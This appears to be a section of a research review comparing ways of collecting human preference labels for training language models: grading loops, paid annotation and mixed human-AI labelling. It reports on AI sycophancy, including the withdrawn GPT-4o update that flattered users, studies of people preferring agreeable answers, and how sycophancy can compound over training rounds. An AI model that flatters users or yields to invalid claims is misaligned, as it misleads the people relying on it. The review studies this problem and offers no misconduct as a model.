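The top-2 assistance experiment by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that people can struggle to tell which candidate is better. People who saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers gained mainly on questions that the model had already answered correctly, and their lead over the model was less than one of the 122 test questions. They also tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. If their choices were used as preference pairs, many of the pairs would only reinforce the model's first answer.

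This was a hard test because the participants were not specialists and the questions were the ones the model was least confident about. But people had little room to help on the wider benchmark either, since unaided people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of its questions.

Quiz experts did much better in a tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI, Take the Wheel*. The 23 players formed teams, and each team picked two AI teammates per game from a pool of 16 systems. The people on a team first agreed on their own answer, then saw both AI answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave the team's final answer. Over 24 matches, the researchers recorded 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

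The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Always picking the correct AI answer when there was one would have given only 77.6%, so the players did better than a perfect choice between the two candidates. A loop that allows only that choice would have lost this improvement.

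Gor and colleagues found that teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time (over-reliance) and kept a wrong answer when an AI had the right one 3.9% of the time (under-reliance). Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer, and over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

The players had several advantages over Xu and colleagues' participants. They were experts, they committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' answers, they could discuss the options, and they learned over several rounds which AIs to trust. The question writers also aimed for questions on which people and AI systems would have different weaknesses. The study didn't test these advantages separately, so it can't show which of them a grading tool should copy.

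The explanations only partly helped players identify the right answer. Players favoured explanations that quoted the question or used similar words, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. A grader could similarly choose a feedback draft because it is polished, even if the other draft is better.

Using two different systems may also have helped, because two answers from one model are more likely to share a mistake. Anyone building a grading loop would have to weigh that advantage against the risk, described earlier, of teaching one model another's style.

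### Clicks that reward pleasing answers

People who can't judge whether an answer is right still know whether they like it. If they choose answers that agree with them, the model can learn sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them when it shouldn't.

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and withdrew in 2025. By the Sunday after its release, staff could see that the model was behaving badly, and they changed its system prompt that night. Restoring the previous version then took about 24 hours.

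Each change in OpenAI's GPT‑4o update had looked beneficial on its own, including changes to memory and to how the model used recent data. None of the company's launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when user tests looked good.

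The case is only indirect evidence about preference pairs, because the thumbs rated single responses and the company used reinforcement learning.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied people's choices directly, using three public datasets of human comparisons. They used an AI grader to score how far each response agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophantic. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time.

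The two responses in a pair were often equally agreeable. When they differed, people tended to choose the more agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers to their own questions, the chosen response was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The difference was 10.6 points in an older Anthropic dataset and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries to study differences in values.

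For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way people were asked matters, since someone picking an answer for themselves may judge differently from someone taking part in a study of values. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the comparison can't isolate that effect. But of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena most resembles a product where users click on the answer they want, and it showed the strongest preference for agreement on these claims.

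Preference training may still be a minor source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

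These findings are compatible, because users can have a real bias towards agreeable answers that adds only a little to a tendency the model learned earlier. But none of the three model families came from a live accept-or-reject loop, so Yang and colleagues' results can't show what repeated training on users' own clicks would do.

In the grading loop, a teaching assistant chooses between draft comments meant for a student. The teaching assistant gains nothing personally from a draft that flatters the student, so this bias should be weaker than in a chatbot. They might still prefer drafts that are less likely to bring complaints, and those may be too generous.

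### When the next round starts from earlier clicks

A mistake in one round can affect the next because the trained model writes the new candidates. If graders choose the friendlier of two equally accurate drafts 55% of the time, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ has to multiply the reference model's odds of writing the friendlier draft rather than the other by about 7.4 to fit that preference exactly. If the developer then uses the newly trained model as the reference for the next round, the same preference multiplies the odds by about 7.4 again.

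| Rounds of training | Friendly drafts, with a new reference model each round | Friendly drafts, with the original reference model throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 86% | 45% |
| 3 | 98% | 45% |

Real training rarely fits a model to the clicks this closely, so the table illustrates the mechanism rather than predicting results. The mechanism is still a reason for developers to keep the original reference model. Once nearly every draft is friendly, graders have few chances to choose a blunt one, so their clicks can't easily reverse the trend.

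Experiments support parts of this explanation. In Ye and colleagues' mathematics test, an unreliable judge chose between a model's own answers, and the model's accuracy fell in every later round of DPO training on those choices. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a formal analysis showing that optimizing against a learned reward can amplify biases in preference data.

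Candidates can also pass on traits that a grader cannot see. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test in which models answer factual questions and a user then tells them they are wrong. Training on neutral preference pairs could make a model more likely to give in, depending on which model had generated the pairs. If half the drafts in a training loop come from another company's model, careful grading might not prevent the trained model from picking up that model's habits.

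The rest is conjecture. Graders' standards might drift towards the drafts they see every week, or graders might check less as the drafts improve, which would raise the flip rate. The anchoring and code review studies make both plausible, but neither kind of study retrained a model on people's choices and then examined how they chose between its new outputs. In the most relevant real deployment, by contrast, Woodrow and colleagues' model improved over its rounds, at least according to the staff who judged it blind.

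The graders' own comments were a safeguard in that loop. At round 5's acceptance rate of 41%, a human-written comment was the winner in about 74% of the training pairs. If acceptance rose to 90%, 1,000 answers would yield 900 pairs from accepted drafts and 200 from human comments, so the human share would fall to 18%. The model therefore gets less outside correction as graders accept more drafts. A developer could compensate by having a few people write comments without seeing any drafts and testing every new model against those comments.

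## How does the loop compare with conventional labelling and with mixed human and AI labelling?

An accept-or-reject loop collects cheap judgements from people who know the work, but usually only one per pair, and only on prompts that come up in that work. Conventional labelling costs more but lets developers choose the prompts and the judges. In mixed methods, a language model labels most pairs and people label the rest. No published experiment seems to have trained the same model on clicks from daily work and on conventional labels, so the evidence for preferring either is indirect.

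### A conventional campaign, step by step

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe building a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They sampled real users' prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, aiming for a range of topics, languages and difficulty, and removed harmful material and personal information. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response.

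Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Those judging science questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed software engineering experience. Under the guidelines, annotators had to flag invalid tasks, rate each response on five qualities, and then pick one of six options, ranging from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". They could also declare neither response valid. They had to justify their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not consult a language model. For an earlier dataset in the series, annotators first had to pass a training course and trial assignments.

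Three to five people judged each pair independently. Some projects, such as Duolingo's, ask a senior annotator to settle disagreements, but Wang and colleagues used a fixed rule. They dropped a pair if anyone had called both responses invalid. Otherwise they averaged the three labels closest to each other, or dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart.

After this filtering, the annotators' agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (the weighting penalizes large disagreements more than small ones). We can infer little about the annotators from this figure, though, because the filter could produce a similar one from random labels. The scale runs from −3 to 3 with no zero, so if five people clicked options at random, at least three would land on the same side. Labels on the same side are never more than two points apart, so the rule would never drop the pair.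 The three labels it kept would be close together because they were selected that way, and their kappa would be between 0.8 and 0.9.

Reward models trained on the annotators' labels did well on two hard benchmarks, so the annotators clearly weren't choosing at random. But agreement between annotators is informative only when measured before filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, and 0.268 for MultiPref, another public dataset.

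### Taste and error

MultiPref keeps every annotator's label, so it shows how much conventional labellers disagree. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a set of about 10,000 pairs with both human and GPT-4 labels. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), 227 people took part, and each pair has labels from two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. About 26% of the labels are ties.

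*Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Even on the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the experts and crowdworkers reached different verdicts 23.6% of the time. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order. As with the votes in *Copilot Arena*, labels that are good enough for ranking models can still be unreliable on individual pairs, which is a problem for DPO because it trains on those pairs.

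Graders can disagree because their tastes differ or because some of them make mistakes. Suppose that in one course all graders share the same taste but misclick 20% of the time, while in another nobody misclicks but 20% of graders prefer the other draft.

| | Clicks for the usual favourite | Two graders agree | A grader repeats their own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same taste, 20% misclicks | 80% | 68% | 68% |
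| No misclicks, 20% with another taste | 80% | 68% | 100% |

Data from a loop with one grader per answer isn't enough to distinguish between these courses. Adding a second grader shows that people disagree, but not why, so the developer also needs some graders to judge the same pair twice. In the three-day repeats described earlier, people matched their own choices only 68% of the time, so such inconsistency probably explains much of the disagreement in real data.

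The loop has one judge per item, and so does some other preference data. *ResponseRank* trains on one randomly chosen label per MultiPref pair to imitate typical data collection. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, has one participant per conversation, and *Whose Gold?* excludes it because no two people rated the same item.

For training, using one judge per pair can even be better than using several. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that a label with a random error rate of $\varepsilon$ is worth about $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a clean one, or 0.36 at 20% error. If three people judge the same pair and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 10.4% and the resulting label is worth 0.63. If they judge three different pairs, the three labels are worth 1.08 together. The developer still needs overlapping judgements on a sample to know the error rate.

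### Time and money

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people compared pairs of ordinary chatbot responses for 100 items from each of two datasets, and the median time per item was 47 to 48 seconds. The average rose to about six minutes when they also explained their reasoning aloud.

Hard material takes far longer to label. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports an average of 419 seconds for a plain choice between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. Marking specific passages as well took only 9% more time, because the annotators had already done the slow work of reading. The researchers turned each disliked passage into an extra synthetic pair, so each item gave an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one.

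At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, a 48-second judgement costs 27 cents and a 419-second judgement costs $2.33. Four judgements per pair, as in MultiPref, would cost $1.07 at the faster speed, not including the contractor's fee and the cost of training and checking annotators.

Actual spending figures are rare. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate that each pair cost 10 to 70 cents and took between ten seconds and five minutes to label. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, at a total cost of between $8,000 and $82,000. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so the true cost was higher.

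A loop can cost less than these prices, but not always by as much as it seems. In the earlier time model, a choice between two drafts took 36 seconds of extra staff time in round 1 of the probability course and none in rounds 2 and 5. If 20% of the clicks in round 1 were wrong, it took 100 seconds to collect as much information as one error-free label provides. A paid annotator who takes 48 seconds per label and is wrong 10% of the time needs 75 seconds to provide the same information. The loop took less extra staff time than this in the rounds where the drafts saved the graders time.

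### Llama 3 and the edited winner

Conventional labelling can closely resemble the grading loop in practice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's paid annotators compared responses from two different models, chose one, and rated how much better it was on a four-level scale. They could then improve the chosen response by editing it or telling the model what to fix. Meta trained with DPO over several rounds, using the improved models to write responses for later rounds.

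For each edited item, Meta ranked the edit above the original winner and the winner above the loser. Using the same ranking in the grading loop would recover the missing comparison between the two original drafts without extra work for the grader. Meta also left out pairs in which the annotator saw only a small difference, which a loop can do only if graders also record how large the difference is.

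Unlike graders, though, Meta's annotators had no use for the text once they had judged it, so an edit was extra work.

### Sending only some pairs to people

A language model can label the easy pairs, so several methods aim to save labour by identifying the pairs that need a person. All the methods below have reported gains, but only some involved new human judgements.

HyPER, the method in *Hybrid Preferences*, chooses the mix of human and AI labels that should produce the best reward model. Miranda and colleagues built many versions of the MultiPref dataset with different pairs assigned to people, trained a reward model on each, and measured its score on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better response. They then fitted a quadratic formula that predicts the score from how many pairs of each kind, such as those with long prompts or similar responses, went to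 people. HyPER uses the formula to compare many possible mixes without training a reward model on each one.

The best mix of human and AI labels beat either kind alone by 7% to 13% on RewardBench. Miranda's *Hybrid preferences* (2024), a shorter account for general readers, adds that human labels on about 37% of MultiPref were enough to beat human labels on all of it. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a person, and that the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for a model.

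The crowdworkers and experts labelled MultiPref afresh, but they labelled all of it, so a developer could have made the saving only with hindsight. The formula also worked on other existing datasets, which suggests a new project could reuse it. The choice of test is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 supplied some of RewardBench's correct answers, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels, and MultiPref's AI labels came from GPT-4. When Miranda and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of several responses on other benchmarks, the gain was only 2% to 3%.

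*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger saving. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the program trains a reward model on those labels. It then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels. Labels near the top are probably right. The program reverses the labels at the very bottom, where the reward model disagrees most, and asks people to label the pairs just above them. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels most likely to be right. The cycle then repeats.

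They ran this on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to relabel everything. People would have had to label 6% of Anthropic's preference data, or 7% of OpenAI's summarization data. The table shows how often a model trained with DPO on each set of labels beat the same model before DPO, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Source of labels | Anthropic data | Summarization data |
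|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "human" | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The program in this experiment looked up "human" labels in the existing datasets instead of asking people, and the researchers had already changed many of those labels. They trained a reward model on the original labels, reversed the 25% (Anthropic) or 20% (summarization) that conflicted with its predictions, and treated the result as the truth. Models trained on the changed labels were better, so many of the originals were probably wrong. But because a reward model had already shaped the "human" answers, it would be easier for RLTHF's own reward models to learn them from a few examples.

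The simulated person also never found a pair difficult, but RLTHF deliberately picks hard pairs for people to label. At 48 seconds each, labelling all 161,000 pairs in Anthropic's data would take about 2,150 hours, and labelling 6% of them would take 129. If the hard pairs took 419 seconds each, labelling that 6% would take about 1,120 hours, and the saving would shrink from 94% to just under half. People would also make more mistakes on hard pairs, and RLTHF would repeat each mistake four times.

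*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the consistency of a model's answers to decide which preference pairs need checking. The model answers each question eight times. The most common final answer becomes the chosen response and the rarest becomes the rejected one. A pair is a candidate for checking if the answers rarely agree. Some pairs with consistent answers are also candidates, if the question is unlike those the model has already got right, because a model can be consistently wrong. The remaining pairs go straight into training with a modified DPO loss. The model also writes new practice questions based on the ones it has answered correctly.

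With 300 checked pairs in each of four rounds, CoAct raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school mathematics from 23.5% to 43.6%. The best competing method reached 39.4% with the same number of checks. Without the self-labelled pairs and the new questions, CoAct reached 36.4%, so this unchecked data contributed 7.2 points of the 20.1-point gain.

CoAct's checker was GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, so the results are not evidence about human labour. The method also needs questions with short final answers that a program can count. Eight draft comments on a student's proof would all be worded differently, so there would be no obvious way to take a majority.

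Skywork-Reward-V2 is the best evidence that new human labelling still matters. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and had people relabel a small part. They trained a reward model, found the human-labelled pairs it got wrong, and retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs for each mistake. A group of language models labelled those, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After eight rounds, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human help. The final dataset had 26 million pairs, of which people had fully checked fewer than half a million.

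In a test of a single round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. When the language models had human-labelled examples to copy, the score was 0.9 points higher than when they had none.

The improvement depended heavily on the information and tools annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. With notes on what a good response to that prompt should contain, the gain was 1.1 points, and with search engines and AI assistants as well, it was 3.2. A grader choosing between two drafts is closest to the first condition, but usually also has a sample solution and knows the course.

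### The methods side by side

| | Accept-or-reject loop | Conventional labelling | Mixed human and AI labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges, and why | People who need a usable output for their own work | Paid annotators following guidelines | A model labels most pairs, and people label the doubtful ones |
| Human cost per pair | From nothing to tens of seconds of extra time | Roughly 50 seconds to 7 minutes per judgement | Nothing for most pairs, and often a long judgement for the rest |
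| Realism of prompts | The prompts that really come up | Real or invented prompts, away from their original setting | Mostly prompts from existing datasets |
| Rare or harmful cases | Only if they occur | Developers can look for them or write them | Developers can send them to people |
| Raters per pair | Usually one | One to five | None for most pairs |
| Measurable agreement | Only with extra repeats | Yes, where raters overlap | Only on pairs that several people label |
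| Privacy and consent | The worker and whoever wrote the prompt both have a stake | Annotators consent by contract, and developers must clear the prompts | As for conventional labelling, but a labelling model also sees the data |
| What a choice means | "I'll use this one" | "This one is better by the guidelines" | "The model's label is right" or "it's wrong" |

Privacy can favour the loop. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues note that a company offering to fine-tune models often can't see all of its customer's data, while the customer's own experts can. Teaching assistants already have permission to read their students' work, but contractors would need to get it. Permission to grade an answer doesn't automatically cover training a model on it, though, and the student takes no part in the loop. Wang and colleagues' contractors obtained every annotator's consent to train on the labels.

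A loop's data covers common cases well but includes few examples of rare ones. If one student answer in 1,000 mentions self-harm, a round with 1,400 training pairs would contain one or two examples. With conventional labelling, developers could commission hundreds, but they don't always want to. Wang and colleagues, for example, filtered such prompts out.

Users' clicks on search results also contain mistakes. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) compares ranking models trained on clicks with ones trained on a language model's labels. The models trained on labels did better overall and on less common searches, but those trained on clicks did better on the most common searches, which collect enough clicks for individual mistakes to average out.

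### The closest thing to a direct test

Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model, with the same settings, on each of about 40 public datasets. Two of these consist of votes from Chatbot Arena, and three come from the HelpSteer series of paid labels.

| Training data | Average of seven benchmarks | Predicting Arena votes | Recognizing correct answers | Ignoring differences in style |
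|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 100,000 votes | 61.7 | 69.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 |
| Arena, 55,000 votes | 62.5 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 55.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 70.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 | 61.5 | 55.9 | 66.3 |
| HelpSteer (the first) | 61.7 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 61.4 |

The larger set of Arena votes predicted other Arena votes better than any other dataset did. Reward models trained on votes were more affected by style, but recognized correct answers about as well or better. Votes therefore seem to predict users' choices well, but to be a poor way to train a model to ignore length and formatting.

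The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and size, so we can't attribute the gaps to who did the judging. Arena visitors also don't have to use the answer they vote for, so they are an imperfect stand-in for people at work. Paying annotators doesn't guarantee good results, since the lowest average, 44.8, came from a dataset based on Anthropic's early harmlessness and attack-testing labels, which paid workers had also made.

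Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to give users' clicks some of the quality control that paid labelling has. They show each user pairs of responses, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Suppose careful people choose the stronger model's response 74% of the time. Someone who clicks at random will choose it 50% of the time, and someone who pays attention to half of the pairs will choose it 62% of the time. After enough clicks, the program can estimate how attentive each user is and drop the least attentive before training with DPO.

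In a test with 400 simulated users making 50 clicks each, dropping the bottom fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate over the original from 60% to 64%. When both responses came from the same model, filtering had no effect. A reward model made the "attentive" choices, so every careful user had the same taste. In a real course, a grader who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter comments would look inattentive, and the filter would remove their clicks. In round 3, graders who accepted a draft split almost evenly between Llama and GPT-4o, so the filter would have had no signal to use.

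### Which method for which judgement

A loop is a good choice for learning style, such as how blunt a comment should be or how much of the solution to give away. The course staff decide what suits their course, and outside annotators would have to guess. Contractors' own habits also affect the labels. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators mostly gave strong preferences and Translated's mostly gave weak ones, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors' training may be one reason. A reward model trained on the English labels picked the better of two concise responses 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the worse response was a longer version. Developers using a loop for style should check for the same length bias, and for a bias towards flattery.

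I would not rely on clicks to teach a model what is correct. Nobody needs to vote on answers that a program can check, such as those to CoAct's mathematics problems, and judging other answers takes time and tools. Liu and colleagues measured how often different ways of labelling matched their carefully checked human labels. On questions with a fairly objective answer, people without AI tools matched 81% of the time, language models alone 75%, and language models guided by similar human-labelled examples 93%. Those were 2025 models, and current ones can probably do more of the checking.

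Hiring experts isn't enough if the question mixes correctness with taste. Wang and colleagues had software engineers judge code by its comments and style as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on those labels picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on one coding benchmark, where guessing would get 50%. For a grading course, assistants' own corrections are a better source than their choices between drafts, because a correction can contain the right answer when both drafts are wrong.

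Safety judgements need conventional labelling, with several trained people per pair and prompts chosen to include the rare cases. Users are poor judges here because a correct refusal disappoints the person who asked. Meta found that its chatbot's users almost never sent a heart after a refusal. People also disagree about where the limits are, and a written policy gives labellers a common standard that users clicking accept or reject don't have. HyPER's results suggest that an AI model could label the clear-cut prompts and leave the moderately worrying ones to people. That would save labour, but someone should check a random sample of the model's labels, because the model may be just as confident when it misjudges a kind of harm.
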